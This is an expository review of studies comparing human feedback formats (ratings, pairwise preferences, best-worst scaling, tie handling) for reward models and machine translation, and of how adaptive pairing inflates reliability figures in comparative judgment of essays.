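*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compares two ways of collecting human feedback to train a translation system. An earlier attempt on a shopping site had failed despite 148,000 user ratings on a five-star scale, and unreliable ratings seemed a likely cause. For the comparison, two systems translated German sentences from recorded talks into English, and the researchers selected 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but far apart on an automatic measure of quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen students saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". A quarter of the items appeared twice, to show how consistent each student was.

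| Krippendorff's alpha | Between raters | Within raters (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, raw | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Ratings, standardised | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Preferences | 0.239 | 0.509 |

Agreement between raters was almost the same for raw ratings and preferences. The researchers standardised the ratings by subtracting each student's average and dividing by that student's standard deviation, so that a harsh student's 3 could count the same as a lenient student's 4. This raised agreement (alpha) to 0.282, a statistically significant increase over the raw ratings, but neither set of ratings differed significantly from the preferences. The students repeated their own judgments more consistently when choosing than when rating, but individuals varied so much that this could be chance (p = 0.16). They also found choosing slightly easier, scoring it 5.7 against 4.8 for rating on a scale from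 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy).

The ranking of the two formats depends on how the least reliable data are removed. When Kreutzer and colleagues dropped the students who contradicted themselves most, alpha was 0.506 for the remaining 8 of the 16 who gave ratings and 0.391 for the remaining 5 of the 14 who chose between pairs. When they instead kept all the students and dropped the items with the most disagreement, up to 30% of the total, alpha was higher for preferences (0.352) than for ratings (0.324).

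Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, later cited the figures of 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that comparisons are not easier to judge than single translations. This is weak evidence because it comes from only 13 students, and especially because the cut-off for self-consistency was 0.49 for ratings but 0.66 for preferences. The unfiltered data show no clear difference between ratings and preferences.

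### Which labels trained the better translator?

Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a reward model on each kind of label. For the ratings, they averaged the standardised scores across students and trained a network to predict the average. For the preferences, they used the Bradley–Terry loss. They then tested both networks on 1,314 new translations by comparing the predicted rewards with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a human one. Better translations need fewer edits, so a more negative correlation is better. The rank correlation was −0.219 for the network trained on ratings and −0.131 for the one trained on preferences.

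Finally, they used each reward model to train the translation system with reinforcement learning and measured the results with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. The system's score rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the rating-based reward model and to 27.8 with the preference-based one. Using only the 8 most consistent students' ratings improved the reward model slightly, to −0.234, but the translation system still scored 28.1.

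Ratings did better than preferences, but probably not because the students gave them more reliably. Kreutzer and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated labels, which had no rater noise because they were calculated from human translations. The gap was at least as large. The correlations were −0.257 for simulated ratings and −0.131 for simulated preferences, and the translation systems scored 28.2 and 27.8, respectively. The advantage may instead come from the amount of information in each label, since 800 scores reveal more about individual translations than 400 choices do. The simulated preferences may also have been a poor imitation of real ones.

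### The same translators in three tasks

The 2018 experiment gave the two formats to different groups of students. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators work in three set-ups:

- In the first, a translator read one translation and marked every error with a category and a severity. Most major errors cost 5 points and most minor ones 1 point, so the translator never chose an overall score.
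- In the second, the translator marked errors in the same way but saw two translations of the same text side by side.
- In the third, the translator saw two translations and only chose between them, with the options "much better", "better" and "about the same".

The texts were news articles, which Song and colleagues divided into 377 passages for Chinese to English and 104 for English to German. They paired translation systems of similar quality because small differences are the hardest to judge. The same three translators judged each passage in all three set-ups. Song and colleagues then converted each translator's labels into a verdict on the pair (first better, second better or tie) and calculated alpha. They left out one translator who had marked far more errors than the others, which reduced the Chinese-to-English passages to 220.

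| Krippendorff's alpha | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Both side-by-side set-ups have higher alphas than the first one, but choosing alone raised alpha by only 0.020 for Chinese and 0.006 for German. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the side-by-side set-ups did not significantly increase agreement among these experts. The largest gain, 0.125, came from translators who saw both German translations and marked the errors in them. Marking errors may have led them to base their verdicts on the same evidence, while translators who only chose could each weigh accuracy and style differently.

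How Song and colleagues calculated alpha also helps explain the small gains. Each verdict in the first set-up comes from two scores by the same translator, so the translator's severity largely cancels out there too. The side-by-side set-ups would probably have had a larger advantage if different people had scored the two translations.

### Marking the same error twice

Side-by-side display made a much bigger difference to how translators marked individual errors. Two translations of one sentence often share a phrase, and if the phrase is wrong in one, it is usually wrong in the other. Song and colleagues checked how often a translator who marked an error in a shared phrase marked it in both translations.

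| Shared errors marked in both translations | One at a time | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, systems shown together | 27% | 68% |
| English to German, systems shown together | 45% | 79% |
| Chinese to English, systems not shown together | 27% | 47% |
| English to German, systems not shown together | 46% | 64% |

When a translator works on one translation at a time, a system can therefore lose points for an error that goes unmarked in its competitor's translation. Some of the improvement is almost automatic, because a translator who sees the same phrase twice on one screen can mark it twice without judging it again. This can't explain the improvement in the last two rows, where the two translations were in different pairs. Song and colleagues suggest that working with pairs sharpened the translators' standards for what counts as an error. But the translators marked single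 translations in 2023 and side-by-side pairs in 2024, so they may have become more consistent just from another year of practice.

Consistent marks can still be wrong, but some evidence suggests that the translators also found more real errors when they saw translations side by side. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 Chinese passages from one system and found many accuracy errors that the translators had marked in the side-by-side comparison but missed when they saw one translation at a time.

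The three set-ups agreed on which system was better in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the plain choices favoured a different system, but the difference was not significant. Song and colleagues estimate that plain choices cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations, which makes them attractive to a developer who only needs to know which system is better.

Agreement on plain choices was lower for longer passages. Between the shortest and longest thirds of passages, alpha fell from 0.297 to 0.208 for Chinese and from 0.314 to 0.165 for German. On the longest third of German passages, which averaged 129 words and punctuation marks, translators agreed more when they marked errors in one translation at a time (0.231). There were only 36 of these passages, so the reversal may be chance. Still, the results are discouraging for comparing chatbot answers, many of which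 are even longer.

### Legal documents written by a language model

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with practising lawyers, found the largest advantage for preferences. The researchers prompted the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three levels of quality for each of 30 realistic legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause in a client's favour. Lawyers from the same pool gave 1,539 scores to single documents using a rubric, a list of specific criteria that add or subtract points, and made 1,530 choices of the better of two documents.

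The researchers measured how well each format recovered the intended order of the three documents, which tests accuracy rather than agreement. The average rank correlation was 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubric scores, the latter not much better than a random order. With only three documents per task, 0.908 could mean that the lawyers' choices produced the right order in about 24 of the 30 tasks and swapped two neighbouring documents in the rest. The choices also took less than half as much time as the rubric scores.

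The gap between the two methods was much smaller for individual judgments. Preferences matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%. Combining many judgments magnifies this difference. Yang and colleagues had an average of 17 choices for each pair of documents. If errors are independent, the majority of 17 judgments is right about 93% of the time when each judgment has a 66.9% chance of being right, and about 64% of the time when each has a 54.2% chance.

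This doesn't show that preferences would beat a simple rating from 1 to 5. A rubric breaks quality into parts, and its total can miss something that an experienced lawyer notices at once. A lawyer giving each document one overall score might have noticed it too, and would have needed less time than with the rubric. The result also depends on how Yang and colleagues created the quality levels. They varied the prompts so that neither format would define quality, and a lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the resulting differences realistic. But if the prompts changed aspects of the documents that the rubrics didn't cover, even perfectly reliable rubric scores would put the documents in the wrong order.

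The advantage can be smaller for simpler tasks. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged image captions using both ratings and comparisons. They agreed more when comparing and described comparisons as more natural and less ambiguous, but they were not significantly faster. A rating took only about ten seconds, much of it spent reading the caption.

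### When a yes-or-no question works better

Some qualities have a threshold, and once two outputs pass it, raters may have no reason to prefer either. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), annotators had to choose the more reasonable of two replies in a conversation. They struggled when both were reasonable, because they thought of a reply as either making sense or not, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no label.

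*IntelliAsk* switched from 1–5 ratings to yes-or-no labels, partly to reduce ambiguity, after over 85% of the ratings turned out to be 1s or 5s. Those ratings could still have been reliable. If most questions really were very good or very bad, two raters could use only 1s and 5s and still agree perfectly.

For the blue sky question, a developer might first ask whether each answer is factually correct, then which is clearer to a ten-year-old. A single preference would mix the two judgments and would not show whether both answers were wrong.

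### Severity and close pairs

Standardising each rater's scores removes much of the advantage that preferences have over ratings. The two raters in the earlier example ranked five answers identically but always scored them one point apart. Their alpha was 0.80 on raw scores and would be 1 after standardising. In Kreutzer and colleagues' experiment, standardised ratings had a slightly higher alpha than preferences. A comparison between preferences and raw ratings may therefore mostly measure differences in how severely raters score, which the researcher could have removed afterwards.

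Standardising each rater's scores only works if raters score enough outputs and get similar mixes of good and bad ones. If one rater gets all the best answers, subtracting that rater's average removes a real difference in quality. When raters' habits differ widely, it may be safer to ask for comparisons instead. Among the experts who judged paintings for Zhao and colleagues, average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%.

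The choice of pairs can matter more than the choice of format. In a study by Kreutzer and colleagues, students who chose between two translations said the hardest part was telling them apart when they were similar or equally bad. Students who gave ratings had other difficulties, such as weighing one type of error against another or scoring a long sentence with a single serious mistake. A dataset full of close pairs therefore makes preferences look unreliable, and one full of long, uneven outputs does the same to ratings.

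Agreement also varies with the subject. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance among several raters, was 0.428. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts. The format was the same for both subjects, yet this difference of 0.155 is larger than any difference between formats in Song and colleagues' table.

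### What ties do to agreement

An undecided rater who has to choose will guess, and the guess adds noise. A tie option avoids the guess, but raters can then disagree about what counts as a tie.

For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six colleagues compare 120 pairs of chatbot answers, then excluded one who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves. When two of the remaining five disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had chosen a side 63% of the time. In the other 37% of disagreements, they had chosen opposite sides.

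The annotators called ties on 23% of the pairs. If two people each call ties at this rate and their ties are statistically independent, exactly one of them will call a tie on 2 × 0.23 × 0.77, or 35%, of pairs. They would disagree on these pairs even if they never preferred opposite answers.

Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected agreement between two raters, averaged 0.68 on pairs where both annotators picked a side. This suggests that they mostly agreed about quality on those pairs, but it doesn't show how much they would agree if they could not call ties. Annotators tend to pick a side when the difference is clear, so leaving out ties leaves out many of the hard pairs. Casu and colleagues did not ask the annotators why they called a tie. Some may have seen no difference, while others may have thought the difference too small to matter.

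The coefficient also depends on how researchers code ties and choices. Casu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.47, about twice that for the plain choices in Song and colleagues' experiment. But they coded each verdict as the name of the winning model, which raises alpha because two labels rarely match by chance when there are six models. When they coded verdicts as a win, a tie or a loss, and gave half credit when one annotator called a tie and another picked a winner, the annotators' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.34.

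Raters differ in how readily they call ties, much as they differ in severity. Zhao and colleagues found that some experts never called a tie between two paintings while one did so in 25.7% of comparisons, and that experts who called more ties agreed less with the group. The rating format also affects how often ties occur. In Song and colleagues' experiment, translators called ties on 16% to 19% of pairs when they chose directly. When the verdicts came from errors marked in single translations, only about 7% were ties, because two error scores are rarely identical. Some of the resulting preferences probably arose only because the translator marked a minor error in one translation and overlooked the same error in the other.

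### Do raters repeat their own choices?

Repeat judgments help separate noise from real differences in taste. When the ten people mentioned earlier compared the same chatbot answers again after three days, they favored the same answer for 34 of 46 strong preferences (74%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (59%).

These samples are too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 60% to 84% for strong preferences and from 41% to 74% for slight ones, and they would be wider if they accounted for only ten people making all the judgments. The agreement expected by chance is also lower than the 50% of a coin flip. All 75 comparisons began with a preference for one side, but people could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. In the full dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. Random second answers with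 the same share of ties would have matched the first ones only 41% of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* uses only strong preferences for its reward model, which left 291 of the 673 preferences that were not ties. The remaining labels are probably cleaner, but the reward model no longer learns from close pairs, where it would be most useful to a developer choosing between two good answers. One alternative is to keep the slight preferences and give them less weight in training.

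People may also change their minds because they had no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no real opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever caught their attention. In two datasets of human feedback, they identified the annotators who contradicted themselves most. Removing these annotators reversed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency therefore pushed the labels in a particular direction instead of averaging out as random noise would.

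Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a 1971 finding that people sometimes choose A over B and yet give B the higher number when they rate each one separately. A rater might choose the simple explanation of the blue sky because its clarity stands out next to the longer one, but give the longer one a higher score on its own because it leaves nothing out. If the rater made the same judgments a week later, both formats would be reliable, but they would still train the reward model to prefer different answers.

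Repeat judgments also can't show whether raters understand the question the same way, because raters can each be consistent while interpreting it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive.

### Choosing the best and the worst

Best-worst scaling gets more comparisons out of each judgment. A rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown, so two decisions settle five of the six possible comparisons. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) gives the usual way of turning these choices into a score:

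score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

A text that appears in eight sets and is judged best in five and worst in one gets a score of (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. The scale runs from −1 to 1.

The strongest evidence for best-worst scaling comes from single words and short phrases. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) collected more than 64,000 annotations with each method on how positive or negative terms were. Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Both are high, but by the Spearman–Brown formula, ratings would need roughly 2.6 times as many annotations to reach 0.98. The advantage was clearest for more complex phrases.

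Split-half correlations suit best-worst scaling better than ordinary agreement measures do. *Word Affect Intensities* (2017), which used the method to measure how strongly words express emotions, explains why. If two words are almost equally intense, people will disagree about which one is the most intense in a set. Both words then get similar scores, as they should. The same argument applies to pairwise preferences. Disagreement on close pairs lowers agreement measures such as alpha, but the final scores can still be accurate if enough people judge each pair.

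People may also find it easier to pick the worst output than the best. In the biodiversity project, two pairs of human annotators reached kappas of 0.56 and 0.51 for the best text in a set, and 0.62 and 0.65 for the worst. The researchers think this is a feature of their texts. If it also holds for chatbot answers, raters who only pick a favourite are making the harder judgment.

None of these experiments used long chatbot answers, and the benefits may not carry over to them. Four words are quick to read, but four 400-word answers total 1,600 words, and the rater has to remember the first answer while reading the last. The method still requires less reading than five separate pairs, which would have the rater read ten answers, counting repeats, instead of four. But the five comparisons aren't independent, so if a rater misses a serious mistake in one answer and picks it as the best, three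 of them are wrong.

Rating scales also differ in reliability. In *Baby Bear* (2024), ten workers rated the sentiment of each review with several kinds of scale. A single slider and a single scale with labelled steps gave more consistent results than interfaces with two scales, and the slider was fastest overall. An experiment that compares preferences with a badly designed rating scale may therefore exaggerate the advantage of preferences.

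### Equal judgments or equal time?

A pairwise judgment requires reading two outputs and an absolute rating requires reading one, so researchers comparing the formats can match the number of judgments or the amount of reading, but not both. Their choice of which to match affects which format looks better.

| Experiment | Raters | Judgments | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | different people | 1,000 ratings and 500 choices, including repeats | not matched |
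| Song and colleagues | same people | same translations in each set-up | not matched; choices cost about a third less |
| Yang and colleagues | same pool | 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices | not matched; choices took less than half the time |
| *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* | not matched | equal number of annotations, but four terms in each best-worst set | not matched |

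Kreutzer and colleagues' students read the same number of translations in both formats, which produced twice as many ratings as choices. This may explain part of the advantage of ratings in training. Yang and colleagues instead matched the number of judgments, which usually favours preferences because each preference covers two outputs. In their study, though, matching the time would have widened the gap further, because the lawyers could have made more than 3,000 choices in the time they spent on rubric scores. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) offers data for a larger test on open-ended chatbot answers, but the numbers are again unequal, with 18,750 ratings and 12,500 other labels, mostly or entirely preferences.

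When answers are long, reading them may take so much of a rater's time that the feedback format hardly affects the total. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to read two long answers and choose one. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took 455 seconds, or 9% more. Once a rater has read both answers, asking for a score for each one as well as a preference probably adds little time, and it lets the developer check whether the scores and preferences agree.

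## How reliable is comparative judgment, and does adaptive pairing inflate the figure?

Comparative judgment, which turns many raters' pairwise choices into scores, needs many choices because each one carries little information. Researchers have reported very high reliability for the method, especially for the adaptive version, in which a computer uses earlier results to choose the next pairs. Barber, in *Five go marking an exam question*, gives the typical claim for the adaptive version as above 0.93, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional marking. Some of this advantage comes from the number of raters who see each item, and some is an artifact of how the computer chooses pairs.

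### A session from start to finish

*Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) describes a session that followed the usual procedure. Fifteen experienced examiners compared 150 handwritten essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. Software paired the essays at random, while ensuring that a chain of comparisons linked every essay to all the others and that each rater saw the same essay as few times as possible. Each rater read 100 pairs on screen and chose the better essay in each, with no option to call a tie. They were asked for an overall impression and told that a gut reaction was fine. A comparison took 3.65 minutes on average.

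The 15 raters made 1,500 comparisons, about 13% of the 11,175 possible pairs, and each essay appeared in 20 of them. Walland and Benton then fitted a model to give every essay a score, checked each rater's choices against those scores, and found that one rater's choices clashed with them. Without that rater's choices, each essay had an average of 18.67 comparisons.

### Letting earlier results choose the pairs

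Random pairing wastes some of the raters' time on pairs with an obvious winner, which add almost nothing to the scores. Adaptive comparative judgment, which the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt described in full in 2012, avoids such pairs. Kimbell led the project at Goldsmiths, University of London, that developed the method, and explains in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (2021) how it worked in a 2009 trial. Twenty-eight raters, most of them teachers, compared 357 portfolios of school design work. The software ran in rounds, each ending when every portfolio had been in at least one new comparison.

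1. In the first round, the software paired portfolios at random and gave each winner a point.
2. In the next three rounds, it paired portfolios that had the same number of points, as in a Swiss chess tournament. This sorted them into five bands, from no points to four.
3. From the fifth round on, it estimated a score for each portfolio from all the results so far and looked for pairs whose scores were about 0.67 apart in log-odds, so that one side had roughly a two-to-one chance of winning.
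4. It estimated the scores again after every round and stopped when they met a set of conditions, which took 17 rounds.

The information in a comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first item wins. A pair in which one item is favored two to one gives 0.22, about 90% of the maximum of 0.25, and is easier to judge than an even pair.

The raters made 3,416 judgments, less than 6% of the possible pairs, and Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, had 23 raters compare 564 geography essays. Their software started adapting after three rounds. From then on, a rater's next pair usually included one essay from the previous pair, so the rater had only one new essay to read. They reported a reliability of 0.97 after about 12 comparisons per essay.

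### What the reliability figure measures

Both figures are scale separation reliability, or SSR:

SSR = (observed variance − mean squared error) / observed variance

The observed variance is the variance of the fitted scores, and the mean squared error is the average of their squared standard errors. Suppose the scores have a variance of 4 and the mean squared error is 0.8. The estimated true variance is then 4 − 0.8 = 3.2, and the SSR is 3.2/4 = 0.80. In the portfolio trial, the standard deviation of the scores was almost 3 and the typical standard error was 0.67, so the SSR was about (9 − 0.45)/9, or 0.95.

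The formula takes both numbers from a single fitted model, so it doesn't test whether other raters would produce the same scores. Split-half reliability, the correlation between the scores from two random halves of the rater group, comes closer to testing that. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, calculated both measures for 101 sessions, using the original data from 41 papers. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half reliability was 0.79.

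Part of this gap arises because each half has only half the comparisons, so its scores are noisier than those from the whole session. The Spearman–Brown formula can correct for this, raising 0.79 to 0.88. Kinnear and colleagues note that the formula's usual justification doesn't apply here, since it comes from tests made up of separate questions, but the corrected figures did agree better with SSR.

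When pairing isn't adaptive, SSR seems to be a reasonable guide to agreement between groups of raters. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) split each of 26 groups of raters in half, in as many ways as was practical, and found that the whole session's SSR estimated the correlation between the halves well. In the 64 sessions that Kinnear and colleagues knew to be non-adaptive, the two measures correlated at 0.86.

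There are exceptions, such as a session with nine novice raters that had an SSR of 0.76 but a split-half reliability of only 0.26. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022) lists three situations in which SSR can be too high: when raters have different ideas of what is better, perhaps when the items differ very little in quality, and when an adaptive algorithm chooses the pairs. Raters commonly have different ideas of what makes a chatbot answer better, so developers who use comparative judgment have good reason to calculate split-half reliability as well.

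### Why adaptive pairing inflates SSR

If 16 essays were exactly equal in quality and raters chose between them by flipping coins, the essays would still end up with different scores due to luck. After four rounds of a Swiss tournament, one essay would have four points, four would have three, six would have two, four would have one and one would have none.

If the software now pairs essays at random, the effect of luck fades. An essay with three points meets opponents of every kind and wins about half of its later comparisons, so its score falls back towards the average. An adaptive algorithm instead pairs it with other lucky essays. It still wins about half the time, but its score stays high because its opponents have high scores. The unlucky essays likewise stay at the bottom because they only meet one another.

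Adaptive pairing also seldom makes the comparisons that would expose the mistake. Suppose that by luck a top group beats a middle group in 8 of 12 comparisons, and the middle group beats a bottom group in 8 of 12. Each gap is 0.69 in log-odds, so the top and bottom groups are 1.39 apart. If raters also compared the top and bottom groups directly and each won 6 of 12, the fitted gap between them would shrink to 0.45. The algorithm seldom picks those pairs because the current scores make the result look predictable.

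The scores therefore spread out too far, and SSR counts the extra spread as real differences in quality. In the example with a variance of 4 and a mean squared error of 0.8, multiplying the scores by 1.5 raises the variance to 9. If the standard errors stay the same, SSR rises from 0.80 to 0.91, even though the raters are no more consistent.

In simulations by Bramley and Wheadon (2015), reported in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, adaptive pairing produced SSR values above 0.8 from random data, where the true reliability is zero. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that a Swiss tournament can cause the same problem, and that the bias may change the order of the items as well as their spread. Many studies use the No More Marking platform, which adds a penalty when fitting the model to limit extreme scores. According to the same paper, current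 penalties don't correct for the effects of adaptive pairing.

### A test with real essays

Simulated raters may behave differently from real ones, so Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, ran an adaptive and a non-adaptive session on the same 150 essays. The essays were each about 500 words long and came from an English exam for 16-year-olds. Eighteen experienced examiners judged adaptive pairs, with 14.4 comparisons per essay, and 16 others judged random pairs, with 13.4 comparisons per essay.

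The adaptive session had an SSR of 0.97. To find out how much adaptive pairing had inflated this figure, Vitello and Bramley also collected comparisons between all possible pairs in a subset of the essays, including pairs that the adaptive algorithm would have avoided. They used the results to estimate how much the adaptive session had exaggerated the spread of the scores, and the corrected reliability was 0.82. Random pairing had an SSR of 0.70. They later revised the corrected figure to 0.84 and the random-pairing figure to 0.72.

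Even the corrected figure is higher than the one for random pairs, so adaptive pairing may have made the scores somewhat more reliable. But *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) found that the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the same students' English coursework and English literature results. The correlations were 0.572 and 0.611 for random pairs, and 0.512 and 0.578 for adaptive pairs. If both sessions had measured the same skill, with reliabilities of 0.72 for random pairs and 0.97 for adaptive pairs, the correlations for adaptive pairs should have been about 16% higher, but they were 5% to 10% lower. With only about 125 students and different raters in each session, the difference could be chance, though it's hard to reconcile with a reliability of 0.97.

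The same pattern appears across many studies. Among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, Kinnear and colleagues found an average SSR of 0.92 in 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 in 32 non-adaptive ones. These sessions also differed in their items and raters, so adaptive pairing may not explain the whole gap.

### What the developers changed

Digital Assess, the company that ran the adaptive software, found this problem itself when it had two teams of raters judge the same philosophy essays for the International Baccalaureate. SSR was 0.95, but the two teams' scores correlated at only 0.64. Two similar earlier studies of the software in mathematics found much higher correlations, 0.86 and 0.87, with an SSR of around 0.9.

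According to Kimbell, Rangel-Smith and Lynch then looked for a solution. In 2018 they reported simulations of sessions with 100 items and 40 rounds, running each combination of settings 40 times. SSR was too high in the first ten rounds whatever the settings, and when raters were inconsistent, the inflation was greater with adaptive pairing. Random pairing caused less inflation but was slower. When raters could distinguish quality sharply, adaptive pairing reached the same true reliability about ten rounds earlier than random pairing.

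Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended raising the minimum gap between the two items in a pair from the original 0.67 log-odds to between 1.5 and 2.5. They also recommended not trusting SSR until a session had run for at least 15 rounds with the smaller gap or 12 with the larger one. In a 2020 discussion with Kimbell, Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 was sensible, that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation, and that reaching an SSR above 0.9 would take 20 rounds. RM Education, which now owns the software, has adopted the changes.

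A wider gap makes adaptive pairing much less efficient. At a gap of 1.5, a comparison carries 60% of the maximum information, and at 2.5 it carries only 28%. If the items' true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considered realistic, random pairs carry about 50% of the maximum on average. The revised algorithm is therefore slightly more efficient than random pairing at a gap of 1.5 and less efficient at 2.5. With a standard deviation of 6.6, which Rangel-Smith and Lynch used to represent expert raters, random pairs carry only about 17% of the maximum, so the revised algorithm has a much greater advantage.

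Bramley asked Kimbell whether adaptivity was worth using, since random pairing gives a secure result after a few more rounds. Kimbell answered that adaptivity should be adjusted by degree rather than switched on or off. For items with a moderate spread in quality, the calculation above supports Bramley's point.

### Choosing pairs of AI outputs adaptively

A developer who ranks a fixed set of models or answers can also use the current scores to choose which pair raters see next. The scores come from the same statistical model as in the essay studies, so adaptive pairing can exaggerate their spread in the same way, and a high SSR is weak evidence that new raters would produce a similar ranking.

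The developer can adapt Vitello and Bramley's method by setting aside some comparisons for randomly chosen pairs, including pairs with very different scores, and checking whether the higher-scoring items win as often as the model predicts. If the model predicts 95% and they win 80%, the scale is too wide. Repeating the whole session with new raters is a more thorough test, but it doubles the number of comparisons. Splitting the raters of one adaptive session into halves is less convincing, because both halves' choices helped determine which pairs everyone saw. Verhavert and colleagues make a similar point about any algorithm that takes earlier pairs into account.

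Active learning for reward models works on a related principle. The developer asks raters to compare the pairs where another label should improve the model most, often those where it is least certain which answer is better. If these pairs really are close, agreement will be low even among careful raters. It is less clear whether the rewards would also spread out too far. In the essay simulations, each item has its own score and is compared repeatedly, while a reward model calculates scores from the text and is often trained on an answer only once. Testing the model on random pairs would show whether its predictions are overconfident, whatever the cause.

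### How many comparisons are enough?

Advice on this question is confusing because researchers count comparisons per item in two ways. If 100 answers each appear in 20 comparisons, there are 1,000 comparisons in total, because each involves two answers. Some researchers call this 20 comparisons per item and others call it ten. The figures below are the number of comparisons in which each item appears.

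Kinnear and colleagues report that a 2019 meta-analysis of 49 datasets by Verhavert and others concluded that an SSR of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item and an SSR of 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Kinnear and colleagues recommend at least 20 comparisons per item for an SSR of 0.80. Walland and Benton's essays needed fewer. When Walland and Benton left out some comparisons at random, the average SSR was 0.38 with 4 comparisons per essay, 0.68 with 8, 0.75 with 10, 0.79 with 12 and 0.82 with 14. The full set, with 18.67 comparisons per essay, gave an SSR of 0.87.

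Researchers often treat an SSR of 0.70 as acceptable, but Kinnear and colleagues advise aiming for 0.80 because SSR tends to be higher than the agreement between separate groups of raters. They split the raters in each non-adaptive session into two groups and calculated SSR for one group. In 32 of the 35 sessions where this SSR was above 0.80, the correlation between the two groups' scores was above 0.70.

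Twenty comparisons per item is closer to a minimum than a comfortable number. Kinnear and colleagues' regression predicts an average split-half reliability of about 0.65 at 20 comparisons and 0.70 at about 40. Doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.05 to split-half reliability and 0.02 to SSR. These are rough averages, because the number of comparisons explains little more than a quarter of the differences in reliability between sessions.

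Reliability also depends on what raters are judging. In three sessions, members of the public compared samples of coffee, ice cream and pizza. SSR stayed below 0.80 even with more than 100 comparisons per item, perhaps because people like different foods. Choices between chatbot answers may have the same problem when they depend on taste, such as a preference for a warm or a formal tone.

Crompvoets and colleagues set a stricter target of 41 comparisons per item. They simulated sessions with 20 to 100 items, random pairs and known true scores to see when the estimates settled close to the truth. Estimating the variance of the scores accurately took many comparisons, though SSR could be useful before then. They note that the right number depends on how many items there are and how much they differ. Because the simulation used only random pairs, 41 comparisons would not necessarily make the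 SSR of an adaptive session trustworthy.

Preference datasets for reward models rarely come near any of these numbers for a single answer, because a reward model can learn from many similar pairs with one label each. The numbers are more useful to a developer who wants to rank a few dozen outputs carefully, for example to build a test set.

### Does comparing beat marking at equal cost?

Comparative judgment is often more reliable than ordinary marking, but comparing essays usually isn't the only difference between the two methods. In a typical exam, one person decides each essay's mark, whereas in comparative judgment a dozen or more raters see each essay and a statistical model combines their choices. Benton and Gallacher tested whether the advantage comes from comparing essays or from the extra raters and the statistical model.

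Benton and Gallacher used the 150 essays from Vitello and Bramley's experiment, which 17 other examiners had each marked out of 40 in an earlier study. For every comparison in the session with random pairs, they looked up the marks that one of these examiners had given the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, breaking ties at random. They then fitted the same model to these artificial comparisons. This kept the pairs, the number of judgments and the statistics the same, but the examiners had never compared the essays side by side.

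They judged the quality of the scores by their correlation with the students' coursework and literature results, because reliability figures for marks and comparisons are on different scales.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with coursework | Correlation with literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Comparisons derived from marks | 13.4 | 93.8 | 0.562 | 0.650 |
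| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
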